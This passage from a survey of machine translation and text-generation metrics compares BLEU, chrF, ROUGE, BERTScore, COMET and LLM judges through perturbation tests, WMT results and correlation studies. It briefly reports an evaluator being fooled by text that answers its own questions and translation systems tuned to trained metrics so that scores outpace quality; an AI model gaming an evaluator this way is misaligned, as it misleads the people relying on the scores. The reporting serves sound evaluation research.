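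A metric passes an example if it gives the unaltered translation the higher score, and a tie counts as a failure. The table shows pass rates in per cent. COMET-QE is a version of COMET that compares the translation with the source sentence and uses no reference.

| Change | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-2 | chrF | BERTScore | COMET | COMET-QE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word replaced by its opposite | 65.4 | 68.9 | 57.7 | 83.8 | 98.3 | 97.0 | 83.7 |
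| Negation added or removed | 91.3 | 94.7 | 96.3 | 90.8 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 83.7 |
| Wrong name | 90.5 | 89.3 | 87.7 | 98.7 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 85.4 |
| Wrong number | 89.0 | 79.6 | 82.5 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 80.4 | 53.2 |
| "He" for "she" or the reverse | 84.1 | 83.2 | 72.6 | 87.6 | 99.1 | 96.5 | 61.9 |
| Phrase left out | 79.2 | 89.4 | 78.7 | 93.1 | 94.2 | 95.5 | 80.2 |
| Last word repeated | 93.2 | 85.4 | 99.7 | 89.9 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
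| All changes | 78.7 | 73.6 | 66.6 | 87.5 | 98.1 | 94.8 | 85.2 |

BLEU does much better on negations than on opposites, for reasons that have little to do with meaning. Adding "didn't" makes the sentence longer and usually breaks up some matching n-grams. Replacing a word with its opposite lowers BLEU only if the original word matched the reference, because swapping one unmatched word for another leaves the score unchanged. Such ties probably explain most of BLEU's failures on opposites, since the opposite of a matching word rarely appears in the reference. ROUGE-2 does even worse because it needs two adjacent words to match. chrF does better because it also counts shared letters, so changing a word is more likely to change the score.

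Omissions can raise a BLEU score, because deleting words that do not match the reference increases precision and the brevity penalty may be too small to offset the gain.

Trained metrics are not better on every test. COMET passed 80.4% of the tests with a wrong number, fewer than BLEU or chrF, and COMET-QE scored only slightly above chance. The sample of about 370 examples with numbers is large enough to make the gap between COMET and chrF convincing. Only 113 examples had pronouns, so BLEU's 84.1% on those has a margin of error of about 7 points.

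### How much an error costs

BERTScore passes nearly every test in the table, but a pass means only that the score fell, perhaps by a tiny amount. Karpinska and colleagues therefore also measured the size of the drop, as a share of the drop for an empty translation:

z = (score of translation − score of altered translation) / (score of translation − score of empty text)

For BERTScore, z averaged 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.067 for a wrong gender pronoun. Lower-casing the whole sentence, which leaves the meaning intact, gave 0.33, a penalty 7.5 times as large as the one for a wrong number.

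This matters because real translations of a sentence differ in many ways at once. BERTScore nearly always gives a lower score to a translation with a wrong number when everything else is identical, but a few harmless differences in style can easily outweigh that penalty. The embedding and trained metrics in the study all had this problem to some degree. Their z ranged from 0.0038 to 0.07 for a wrong number and from 0.086 to 0.72 for repeating the last word four times, even though readers can ignore the repetition but can't recover the right number.

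Hanna and Bojar (2021), in *A Fine-Grained Analysis of BERTScore*, likewise found that BERTScore can detect differences in important content words but is less sensitive to smaller errors, especially when the candidate resembles the reference in wording or style. References made by correcting the candidate keep most of its wording, so they may make BERTScore less sensitive to these errors.

### Missing endings and copied articles

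The most detailed tests on summaries come from He, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*. As *References Matter* did later, they used the original CNN/DailyMail highlights as candidates and ten newer human summaries of each article as references. They damaged the highlights for 100 articles in 18 ways and checked whether the average score kept falling as the damage increased.

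The metrics passed most of these tests. Neither ROUGE nor BERTScore failed when the researchers negated sentences or swapped nouns, verbs or names within a summary. But the swaps were crude. For example, one turned "she went to the office" and "she talked to her staff" into "she went to the staff" and "she talked to her office". Swapping two whole clauses around "because" changes far fewer n-grams.

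Truncating a summary removes information and often leaves an unfinished sentence, but surprisingly it did not consistently lower ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L or the F1 version of BERTScore. As the summaries got shorter, BERTScore's recall fell while its precision rose, and the two changes cancelled out. He et al. suspect that summaries of the same article have more in common at the beginning than at the end.

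The formula for ROUGE shows when this happens. With m matching n-grams, c n-grams in the candidate and r in the reference, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2m / (c + r)

Suppose someone cuts k n-grams from the end, of which j had matched. F1 then rises whenever

j / k < F1 / 2

If a summary and its reference each have 50 words and share 18, the ROUGE-1 F1 score is 0.36. Cutting the summary's ending raises the score if fewer than 18% of the words cut match the reference. For example, if three of the last 20 words match, cutting those 20 words raises the score to 30/80, or 0.375. Summaries often have ROUGE scores in this range, and cutting even a good ending can raise the score if its wording differs enough from the reference.

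He et al. recommend reporting precision, recall and F1 together, or giving recall more weight. Recall alone would be easy to exploit, though. When they submitted the entire article as its own summary, BERTScore's recall was 0.332, higher than the 0.266 for the human summaries, while F1 fell from 0.223 to 0.065.

BLEU passed all of He and colleagues' translation tests but failed on a fifth of the examples in *DEMETR*. The two studies count differently. He and colleagues compare averages over a whole data set, so BLEU can pass even if its score drops on only some sentences and stays the same on the rest. Karpinska and colleagues count every sentence separately. He and colleagues caution that BLEU still agrees less well with human ratings than newer metrics do. A metric that penalises almost any departure from the reference will pass many tests for errors, but it will also penalise good translations.

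### Fluent text with the wrong content

Reference-based metrics are best at detecting text that reads well but has nothing to do with the task. Karpinska and colleagues replaced some translations with unrelated sentences, shuffled the words of others, and deleted all the text of others. BLEU, chrF, METEOR and BERTScore gave the altered version a lower score every time. COMET-QE, which does not use a reference, scored the real translation higher than the unrelated one only about half the time.

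He et al. found a similar weakness in UniEval, a trained metric that asks a language model yes-or-no questions about a summary. They replaced the summaries with a message that answered the questions, beginning "Answer: Yes, this is a really coherent and consistent summary". UniEval's overall score was 0.905 for this message and 0.864 for the human summaries. ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126.

COMET-QE also failed on subtler changes of content. In one example, the candidate said that two German parties "blamed the State government for shared responsibility". A language model replaced words one at a time until the parties were blaming "the federal government for its failure", and the score rose by 18.6%. On the same translation data, all the reference-based metrics passed this test on average.

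Every year, research groups contribute challenge sets, which are collections of difficult or altered examples, to the WMT evaluation of translation metrics. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 sets still exposed major weaknesses. Fluent but irrelevant text could mislead automated evaluators, which also showed systematic gender bias, gave unstable scores to poor or unusual translations, and correlated poorly with human judgement in languages with little training data.

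These conclusions are about automatic evaluators in general. The main scoring task covered 48 evaluators, including many trained metrics and LLM judges, with BLEU, chrF and BERTScore only as baselines. The earlier tests suggest that irrelevant text is mainly a problem for evaluators that work without a reference. Languages with little training data are more likely to be a problem for BERTScore, which needs a language model that represents the language well, than for BLEU or chrF, which need only a reference and a sensible way to split the text.

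### Changes that should not affect the score

Overlap metrics are well known for penalising harmless paraphrases. Zouhar and Bojar's Czech headline in effect tests this by changing the reference instead of the translation, and its BLEU score ranged from 10 to 100 across 13 acceptable references. Embedding and trained metrics handle synonyms better, but they can also be too sensitive to changes. In *Robustness Tests for Automatic Machine Translation Metrics with Adversarial Attacks*, Huang and Baldwin (2023) altered words and characters in translations and asked people to rate the results. BERTScore, BLEURT and COMET tended to penalise the alterations more heavily than people did.

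*BERTScore is Unfair* (2022) tests for social bias with pairs of sentences that deserve the same score. In one reference, a carpenter makes a desk for a clerk "because the clerk needed a desk". The candidates replace "the clerk" in that clause with "she" or "he", and nothing in the sentence favours either. After rescaling, the BERTScore was 70 for the version with "she" and 39 for the version with "he". In another reference, a chief tipped a housekeeper "because the chief was satisfied", and the scores were 43 for "she" and 63 for "he".

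The researchers built 396 such pairs for gender and between 62 and 179 each for race, religion, age, physical appearance and socioeconomic status. They rescaled each metric's scores so that the lowest in the data set became 0 and the highest 100, then averaged the absolute difference within pairs. For gender, the average was between 7 and 21 points for the five metrics that use language models, including BERTScore and BLEURT. It was below 1.3 for BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, chrF and NIST, a variant of BLEU.

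The overlap metrics do well here because neither "he" nor "she" appears in the reference, so both count equally as mismatches. BERTScore has to match the pronoun to some word in the reference, and language models learn from their training text to associate "she" with some occupations and "he" with others. In MoverScore, a related embedding metric, the researchers found that "she" matched "nurse" while "he" matched only "the".

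These figures are hard to interpret because the measure uses absolute differences, so it also counts cases in which a metric favours the pronoun that goes against the stereotype. Also, a gap of 20 points is 20% of the score range within this small set of similar sentences, which may be a small difference in the original score. In the examples, the metrics still favour the stereotypical pronoun, and a developer who picks the highest-scoring system could choose one that guesses gender from occupation.

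Replacing the language model inside BERTScore can reduce its gender gap. The gap was 4.4 points with BERT-large and 2.1 with a version of the model trained on text with the gendered words swapped. The correlation with translation ratings hardly changed, from 0.796 to 0.794.

### What a better reference would repair

Many of the failures come from a reference that happens not to contain the right words. *DEMETR* has one reference per sentence, and BLEU's 65.4% on opposites is roughly the share of cases in which the original word matched it. If a second, independent reference matched equally often, at least one of the two would contain the word in

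1 − (1 − 0.654)² = 88%

of cases. Real references overlap, so the gain would be smaller, and nobody has run this test on *DEMETR*. The truncation results point the same way. All the metrics detected missing endings in single sentences from WMT, where the two human translations usually differed by only a few words. Several of them, including the F1 version of BERTScore, missed the cuts in summaries, where the endings probably had less in common.

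A second reference could also remove the gender gap in the carpenter sentence. If one reference said "she" and the other said "he", each candidate would match a reference perfectly, and taking the higher score would give both candidates the same score.

But no reference makes a metric weight errors by their importance. More references may give a correct translation credit for its synonyms, but an overlap metric still counts a wrong number as only one mismatched word. More references don't fix this for BERTScore either, because its small penalty for wrong numbers comes from its vectors. When He and colleagues searched for damaging edits that BERTScore would not penalize, they found that changing "seven coworkers" to "eight coworkers" raised the score slightly. Such edits escaped a penalty only in some sentences, and general rules based on them did not do so across the whole data set.

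A reference also can't be used to check a claim it doesn't cover, but in translation an evaluator can check the claim against the source. *ACES* (2022), a challenge set with 36,476 examples in 146 language pairs, recommends that developers give more weight to the source and less to overlap with the reference, and combine metrics with different strengths. The table above supports the second recommendation, because chrF detected far more wrong numbers than COMET, while COMET detected more reversed meanings.

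### Invented errors and real ones

Altered texts let researchers isolate one error, but they do not show how often it occurs. He et al. acknowledge that their synthetic errors do not cover real errors well. Current language models rarely drop the subject of a sentence or repeat its last word four times, so success on those tests is weak evidence that a metric is useful today. A wrong number or a subtly changed claim is a more realistic danger because it leaves the text fluent.

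The older sets also miss newer faults. Lavie and colleagues mention LLM translators that add unnecessary text or answer in the wrong language. *DEMETR* contains only single sentences translated into English, mostly news and informational text, so it cannot test for contradictions between sentences. For open-ended writing, He and colleagues did not test BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore.

Estimating the practical damage requires multiplying how often each error occurs in current output by how often the metric misses it and how much it matters to readers. Perturbation tests measure only the second of these, and only on pairs of texts that differ in that error alone. Ratings of real output are therefore still necessary, even though they make it harder to identify the cause of a metric's mistakes.

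## What the yearly translation evaluations show

The largest regular collection of human ratings comes from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), whose organisers use it every year to test metrics. BLEU and chrF did badly in these tests for years, but in 2025 both finished ahead of COMET and the other trained metrics, a result researchers have only partly explained.

### How WMT ranks the metrics

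Lavie and colleagues report that the 2025 evaluation covered 16 language pairs, with about 20 translation systems each. Professional translators wrote references from scratch for 14 of the pairs, and the comparison with BLEU and chrF includes only those 14. For most pairs, raters marked the errors in a translation and then scored it on a slider from 0 to 100, where 33 meant "flawed" and 66 "good". For the other two pairs, the score came from a list of errors, with one point off for each minor error and five for each major one.

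At the system level, WMT has used soft pairwise accuracy since 2024. Ordinary pairwise accuracy is the agreement rate on pairs of systems. It penalises a metric as much for reversing two nearly equal systems as for putting a terrible one above an excellent one. The soft version also considers how certain each ranking is. For systems A and B, a statistical test on resampled scores gives a p-value near 0 if A is clearly better, near 0.5 if the test can't separate them, and near 1 if B is clearly better. With p_h for the human ratings and p_m for the metric,

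credit for the pair = 1 − |p_h − p_m|

and the final score is the average over all pairs. Suppose p_h is 0.45 and p_m is 0.55. The metric has the order wrong but still gets 0.90, because neither side is at all sure. If p_h were 0.02, the same metric would get only 0.47.

At the segment level, the measure is tie-calibrated accuracy, which compares only translations of the same source text. A metric is right about a pair if it puts the two translations in the same order as the rater, or if both treat them as tied. Raters often give two translations the same score, whereas BERTScore almost never does. The organisers therefore count differences in a metric's scores below a threshold as ties, and choose the threshold that gives that metric the highest accuracy. Suppose a rater gives three translations 80, 80 and 60, and a metric gives them 0.71, 0.70 and 0.50. Without a threshold, the metric is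 right on two of the three pairs. With a threshold of 0.02, it is right on all three.

Flipping a coin for each pair would give an accuracy of about 40% on this scale, rather than 50%, because raters tied some pairs and a coin flip never predicts a tie. Lavie and colleagues included a model that sees only the source text, so it has to give every translation of that text the same score. Its accuracy was 0.193, which means that raters tied about 19% of the pairs, and a coin flip would be right on half of the rest.

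### The verdict up to 2024

Earlier WMT evaluations used the Pearson correlation for whole systems. In *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020), Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn showed that a few outlying systems could inflate it. In an invented example, four good systems have human scores of 80, 81, 82 and 83 and metric scores of 31, 33, 30 and 32, so the correlation is exactly 0. Adding one terrible system, with a human score of 50 and a metric score of 10, raises the correlation to 0.99, even though the metric is still useless for choosing among the good systems.

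From 2021, WMT used pairwise accuracy, which is harder to distort but can still be distorted. In the example, adding the terrible system raises it from 3 of 6 pairs correctly ranked to 7 of 10.

The older metrics did poorly in the evaluations of the following years. *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022) is subtitled "Stop Using BLEU – Neural Metrics Are Better and More Robust". BLEU and chrF stayed near the bottom of the rankings in 2023 and 2024, while trained metrics led even on translations written by LLMs. In 2024, the average of the system-level and segment-level results across three language pairs was 0.617 for BERTScore, 0.608 for chrF and 0.589 for BLEU.

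Poor references explain at most part of this. Kim and colleagues checked how the human references ranked when experts rated them alongside the machine translations. In 2022 and 2023, the reference ranked first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 it ranked first in none. It was second of 15 for Japanese–Chinese and eighth of 15 for English–Spanish, and the two English–German references were sixth and ninth of 19. Weaker references could have hurt BLEU in 2024, but "Stop Using BLEU" dates from 2022, when the references ranked first for English–German and English–Russian.

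### The reversal in 2025

The table gives the 2025 averages over the 14 language pairs with references. YiSi-1 is an embedding metric like BERTScore but gives more weight to rare words. MetricX-25 is a trained metric. TASER prompts OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a translation before scoring it.

| Metric | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 |
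| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.530 |
| TASER, with reference | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER, no reference | 0.833 | 0.499 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 as judge, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Model that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |

The best LLM judges were clearly better than chrF and BLEU at ranking whole systems. For single segments, YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore took the top three places. BLEU ranked sixth at both levels, so the strong segment-level results for reference-based metrics came mainly from the other metrics.

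The segment-level lead is also small, with YiSi-1 right on about two more pairs in a hundred than COMET-22. The tie threshold can only raise a metric's accuracy, so without the threshold chrF would have been right on at most about 69% of the pairs that raters did not tie (0.554 / 0.807).

GPT-4.1 ranked whole systems better than anything else, yet its segment-level score of 0.489 was slightly lower than that of a model that saw neither the source nor the reference. A likely reason is that an LLM asked for a score out of 100 uses only a few round numbers, so many translations of the same text tie. The threshold can turn small differences into ties but can't break existing ones. Averaged over a whole test set, coarse scores still give a precise result for each system. GEMBA-v2, which used the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with a different method, reached 0.533 on segments, so GPT-4.1's lower score probably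 reflects how it gave its scores as much as how well it could judge.

The two versions of TASER are better evidence about the effect of references, because both used the same model. With the reference, TASER's segment-level accuracy rose from 0.499 to 0.549, but its system-level score rose only from 0.833 to 0.846.

Lavie and colleagues also worked out how large a difference in metric score has to be before human raters' scores are likely to differ too. If two systems differed by 3.0 BLEU points or 2.8 chrF points, there was an 80% chance that the raters' scores for them differed significantly. BLEU differences of 0.87 points or more were usually statistically significant in themselves. An improvement of 1.5 BLEU points can therefore be statistically significant without giving much assurance that people would notice it. Lavie and colleagues advise running significance tests and human evaluations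 instead of relying on these cut-offs.

### Harder texts and more languages

Changing the measure of agreement made almost no difference to the results. Soft pairwise accuracy averages BLEU over segments, which is not how BLEU is defined for a whole system, so Lavie and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary pairwise accuracy and the standard system-level scores. BLEU's agreement with human judgement went from 0.770 to 0.767, chrF's from 0.789 to 0.783 and COMET-22's from 0.709 to 0.701.

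Lavie and colleagues suggest that the test data may explain the result. The organisers had deliberately picked source texts that were hard to translate. The segments were longer, more like paragraphs, so there were fewer of them. The evaluation also covered many more languages than before, with a wider range of translation quality. Lavie and colleagues did not test these explanations separately and say the result needs further analysis.

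Segment length is a plausible cause. According to WMT (2026), the segments up to 2024 were single sentences. Longer segments average out some of the noise that chance differences in wording add to an overlap score. Averaging over four sentences would halve this noise if it is independent between sentences. This helps only if a system that translates one sentence of a paragraph better also tends to translate the next one better, which seems likely. Trained metrics could benefit from the same averaging, but many of them were trained on ratings of single sentences. COMET-22, for example, was trained mostly on WMT ratings from 2017 to 2019.

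New languages are a problem for trained metrics for a similar reason, since these metrics do worse on languages and subjects missing from their training data, whereas chrF only needs a reference. A wider range of translation quality should help every metric, as in the example with the terrible system, so it can't by itself explain why the metrics' ranking changed.

Some systems also failed badly on the new languages, translating into standard Arabic instead of Egyptian or writing Serbian in the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic. Overlap metrics did not catch these failures easily, even though a text in the wrong alphabet shares almost no characters with the reference. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator could identify translations that raters had scored below 10. For Serbian, the F1 score was 17% for chrF, 18% for BLEU, 50% for BERTScore, 73% for Claude 4 and 86% for a second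 human rater. For Bhojpuri, it was 36% for chrF, 39% for BLEU and 61% for Claude 4. The good results of chrF and BLEU therefore probably did not come from detecting very bad translations.

The choice of texts may also have helped chrF a little. To save money, the organisers had people rate only the half of the inputs on which the systems' translations differed most, as measured by chrF. This excluded the texts that give the least basis for telling the systems apart with chrF.

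### Systems tuned to a metric

The best-supported explanation is that some translation systems had been optimised for the trained metrics. A developer can use a metric as part of the reward in training, or have the system generate many translations of a text and output the one that a metric scores highest. Either way, the metric's score rises faster than the quality, so the metric overrates that system in the evaluation. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its automatic ranking might favour systems that use a metric to choose their output.

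Lavie and colleagues tested this by repeating the system-level comparison without the systems suspected of being tuned to a metric. They kept mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services, which were very unlikely to have been tuned that way.

| Metric | All systems | Selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
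| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| Model that sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.684 |

COMET-22's gap behind chrF shrank from 0.080 to 0.016 on the selected systems, so the tuned systems account for about four fifths of it. Even on the selected systems, COMET-22 was still only level with BLEU, whereas the trained metrics had been well ahead in earlier years. This test does not explain the segment-level results, because Lavie and colleagues repeated only the system-level comparison.

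The largest gain in the table went to the model whose only input is the translation. It was trained on earlier WMT ratings and could only score how good a text looked by itself. Tuned systems may have learned to write text that such models score highly, whether or not it matches the source.

BLEU and chrF kept their scores because hardly anyone optimises a translation system for them now. If developers went back to tuning systems on chrF, it would presumably become less reliable too. Lavie and colleagues warn against evaluating a system with any metric used in its training.

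A related effect may have arisen when the organisers used automatic metrics to choose which systems people would rate. If those were mostly trained metrics, bad systems that trained metrics overrated were more likely to be chosen, which would make trained metrics look worse on the selected systems.

Kanojia and colleagues later reanalysed the 2025 ratings for seven language pairs and 37 systems, using three trained metrics that need no reference. MetricX-24's ranking of the systems had an average Kendall's tau of 0.29 with the human ranking. CometKiwi reached 0.17 and xCOMET 0.12. If there are no ties, a tau of 0.12 means agreement on about 56% of pairs. On single segments, all three metrics agreed with people on 56% to 58% of pairs. The reanalysis did not include BLEU or chrF, but it makes it less likely that the trained metrics did poorly in 2025 only because of the choice of measure. It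 used the same human ratings, so any fault in them would affect it too.

### Good and bad references in 2025

The 2025 data also allow a rough test of what the reference contributes. In five language pairs, including English–Estonian and English–Icelandic, people rated the human reference alongside the machine translations and it was alone in the top group. In English–Russian, English–Chinese and Czech–German, it placed between 9th and 13th among about 20 translations. Lavie and colleagues compared each evaluator's average system-level score on these two sets of language pairs.

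| Evaluator | Change from good to poor references |
|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | −0.163 |
| chrF | −0.152 |
| BLEU | −0.151 |
| BERTScore | −0.148 |
| COMET-22 | −0.043 |
| Llama 3.1 8B as judge, no reference | +0.199 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B as judge, no reference | +0.178 |

The groups contain different languages, so the changes can't all be due to the references. The small LLM judges were given no references, and they probably improved because they handle Russian, Chinese and German better than Estonian or Icelandic. This makes the fall in the overlap and embedding metrics' scores more informative, because it happened on languages that were easier for other evaluators. COMET-22's scores fell much less, possibly because it also uses the source text.

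One group has only three language pairs, so a single unusual language could change these averages substantially. Still, the pattern fits the experiments in which researchers changed only the reference. It also means that chrF's 0.789 averages distinctly better and worse results, and that a developer with a weak reference is likely to get one of the worse ones.

One type of error in the references can change a ranking. Kim and colleagues had a language model replace names in references with other names of the same kind, for example swapping one painter for another. When they ranked nine translation systems with these references, up to 8 of the 36 pairs of systems changed order.

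### The 2026 evaluation

It is unclear whether the reversal lasted. WMT presented its next evaluation of metrics in Budapest on 28 October 2026. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* gives the report's subtitle as "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", which suggests that small language models did well but does not show where BLEU and chrF ranked. WMT had planned to include both again, along with BERTScore, YiSi-1, COMET-22 and newer LLM judges such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

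Even a repeat of the 2025 order would be hard to interpret, because WMT changed how it makes references. The 2026 task lists 21 language pairs, with references planned to come from people editing machine translations or from automatic generation and selection (WMT, 2026). Raters also saw three translations at once instead of one at a time.

Edited machine translations can make overlap metrics look more reliable than they are. In *LocQE* (2026), Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker had annotators rate English–German texts in three versions: a machine translation, an AI's edit of it and a person's final edit. BLEU, chrF and TER correlated with the ratings much better than in earlier work. The researchers call this a bias of the setting, because later versions tend to stay close to the original. At WMT, a reference made by editing one system's translation will favour that system over its competitors.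 This could make the metric's ranking better or worse, and it helps only if the system should rank near the top.

Kanojia and colleagues provide the best evidence so far on chrF in 2026. They built references for 16 language pairs without human translators. Seven models translated each document, MetricX picked one translation, and GPT-5.5 repaired a few of the chosen translations. The researchers then ranked the competing systems by chrF and compared the result with the human ranking. Kendall's tau was 0.63 over all 16 pairs and 38 systems. For 1,363 segments, they also had translations written from scratch by a person. When they ranked 30 systems on these segments, tau was 0.83 with the machine-made references and 0.82 with the human ones.

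A tau of 0.83 is an agreement rate of about 91% if there are no ties, and the difference of 0.01 amounts to about two of the 435 pairs of systems. So the machine-made references worked as well as the human ones for this purpose, although raters scored them lower as translations, with an average of 78.0 against 83.7 for the human translations of the same segments. As with the German paraphrases, the better translations did not make better references. The test used only chrF and compared only whole systems, so it does not address the surprising segment-level result of 2025.

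GPT-5.5 had an advantage because it had written 23% of the machine-made references. It had the highest chrF score of any system, 64.0, although people ranked it eighth. The overall ranking remained accurate because this advantage affected one system among many. It would matter far more to a developer comparing GPT-5.5 with one close competitor.

MetricX's error was larger when it was used to choose the references. Of the seven models that produced candidate translations, TranslateGemma, a specialised translation model, had the best average MetricX score. But people gave the TranslateGemma translations chosen as references an average of only 54.1 out of 100, compared with 79.0 for those from GPT-5.5 and 80.9 for those from Gemini. Harder documents probably don't explain the gap, since Gemini's own entry in the contest scored 82.8 on segments where a GPT-5.5 or Gemini translation was chosen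 and 82.5 where a specialised model's was. Kanojia and colleagues had warned that some of the models might have been tuned on the same kinds of metrics that were used to choose between them.

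## Correlation studies where the answer has fixed content

Outside translation, the evidence only partly supports the expectation that overlap metrics do best where a correct answer must contain particular words, such as a person's name, a section of a statute or a diagnosis. Correlations with human judgement on such tasks range from above 0.9 to below zero, and some of the best and worst results are for short answers.

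### Short factual answers

In *CUS-QA*, Libovický, Helcl and colleagues (2025) asked language models about facts that are well known in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but hardly anywhere else. Native speakers wrote the questions and reference answers from Wikipedia pages, in their own language and in English. Some questions are about a photograph, such as which Slovak cave it shows. Most of the reference answers are short noun phrases, about 20 characters long in Czech and Slovak and over 30 in Ukrainian.

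Two native speakers judged each model's answer against the reference, and an answer counted as correct only if both accepted it. They rarely disagreed (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, averaged 0.84). The table gives the metrics' correlations with these verdicts. The first four columns compare five models on text questions and five on image questions. The last column gives correlations across single answers to text questions, where the verdict is coded as 1 for correct and 0 for wrong.

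| Metric | Text, Pearson | Text, Spearman | Images, Pearson | Images, Spearman | Single text answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.67 | – |
| chrF | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.48 |
| BERTScore | 0.86 | 0.82 | −0.11 | −0.27 | – |
| BLEURT | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| LLM judge with reference | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.79 |

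On text questions, all three overlap metrics have Pearson correlations above 0.85, but only chrF has a Spearman correlation above 0.85. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, was often 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate than the others, and such an outlier can inflate Pearson's correlation. Libovický and colleagues attribute the good results to the many names in the answers, since a name is either present or absent.

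BLEU's result is the most surprising, because its scores were almost zero but still ranked the models roughly. The best model scored 4.7 out of 100 on the Czech questions, as few answers are long enough to share four consecutive words with the reference.

The averages seem to contain an error. In the detailed results for text questions, the automatic scores listed for Ukraine are identical to those for Czechia, and the published Ukrainian correlations match the ones these scores produce. Leaving Ukraine out hardly changes the averages, and gives a Spearman's correlation of 0.75 for BLEU, 0.88 for chrF and 0.83 for ROUGE-L.

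The image questions were much harder, and even the best open model answered fewer than 30% correctly, so a metric's average depends mainly on how closely the wrong answers resemble the reference. On English questions about Ukrainian photographs, people accepted 19.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 and 8.8% of those from Idefics, but Idefics had the higher BERTScore (0.233 against 0.175). BERTScore matches every word to the most similar word in the other text, so a short answer with the wrong name can probably score higher than a sentence with the right one.

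The results for single answers also depend on the language. chrF correlated better with human judgement than ROUGE-L in Czech (0.72 against 0.66) and Slovak (0.65 against 0.58), where names change their endings. In English the two were closer. In Ukrainian, chrF's correlation was 0.63 and ROUGE-L's only 0.15. This may be because one widely used ROUGE package discards non-Latin letters by default. ROUGE-L scores on Ukrainian image questions were indeed close to zero, with 0.023 for the best open model.

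### When the answer is longer than the reference

In *BALSAM*, Al-Matham, Darwish and colleagues (2025) found much weaker agreement in Arabic. Three judges rated the outputs of 22 models for 254 questions on a scale from 0 to 3, for a total of 16,764 judgements. The questions came from 13 categories, with about 20 in each. Averaged over the categories, the Pearson correlation with the judges' mean rating was 0.11 for ROUGE, 0.13 for BLEU and 0.18 for BERTScore. The judges' ratings had an average correlation of 0.75 with each other.

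SILMA-9B, a small model, came first on the automatic leaderboard, although people ranked it 18th. Its answers were terse, like the references. When the reference was "Paris", SILMA-9B gave the same one-word answer and the other models wrote 25 words or more. A 25-word answer containing "Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of 1/25, so its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2/26, or 0.08. BLEU without smoothing is zero for any answer to such a question, even "Paris" itself, because a one-word reference has no sequence of two, three or four words.

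Arabic word forms make this worse. Arabic attaches "the" to the noun, so BLEU and ROUGE treat "book" and "the book" as two different words. One such mismatch has little effect on the score of a long text, but it reduces the score of a one-word answer to zero.

To remove the surplus text, Al-Matham and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract the answer from each output, then scored only the answer. The table shows how the correlations changed in some categories.

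| Category | ROUGE | BLEU | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.34 → 0.81 | 0.32 → 0.49 | 0.41 → 0.85 |
| Information extraction | 0.14 → 0.66 | 0.51 → 0.77 | 0.03 → 0.69 |
| Translation | 0.51 → 0.81 | 0.48 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.83 |
| Reading comprehension | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.30 → 0.01 | 0.41 → 0.27 |
| Sequence tagging | 0.54 → −0.24 | 0.09 → −0.79 | 0.69 → 0.18 |
| Summarisation | −0.39 → −0.75 | −0.19 → −0.68 | 0.09 → −0.60 |
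| All 13 categories | 0.11 → 0.33 | 0.13 → 0.19 | 0.18 → 0.35 |

For question answering, extraction removed most of the problem without changing the metric or the reference. It made results worse for summarisation, perhaps because the whole output is the answer. Each category has so few questions that the exact figures are unreliable. The average correlation over all categories remained low, while Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge of the extracted answers had an average correlation of 0.92. The benchmark now uses only this judge.

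The same length problem has affected research on detecting hallucinations, the false statements that language models make fluently. A detector rates how suspicious each answer is. To test detectors, researchers need to know which answers are false, and many have counted an answer as false if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) examines this practice on three question sets with answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

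The cut-off fails for a simple reason. If the reference has r words and the answer has c, at most r words can match, so

ROUGE-L F1 ≤ 2r / (r + c)

This is below 0.3 whenever c is more than about 5.7 times r. With a two-word reference, any answer of 12 words or more therefore counts as false, even if it contains the reference word for word.

Three annotators checked 200 of Mistral's answers. Of the answers that ROUGE-L marked as false, 40% were false, compared with 74% for GPT-4o mini as a judge. Each method caught 96% of the false answers. The researchers deliberately included many cases in which the two methods disagreed, so these error rates are not typical.

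The mislabelled answers made some detectors look much better than they were. The study measures detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random correct one, so 0.5 is chance. One detector, perplexity, uses how improbable the model's own words were. On Mistral's answers to one question set, perplexity's AUROC was 0.852 with ROUGE-L labels but 0.584, not far above chance, with the judge's labels. The paper calls this a drop of 45.9%, but it divides by the lower score. As a share of the higher score, the drop is 31%.

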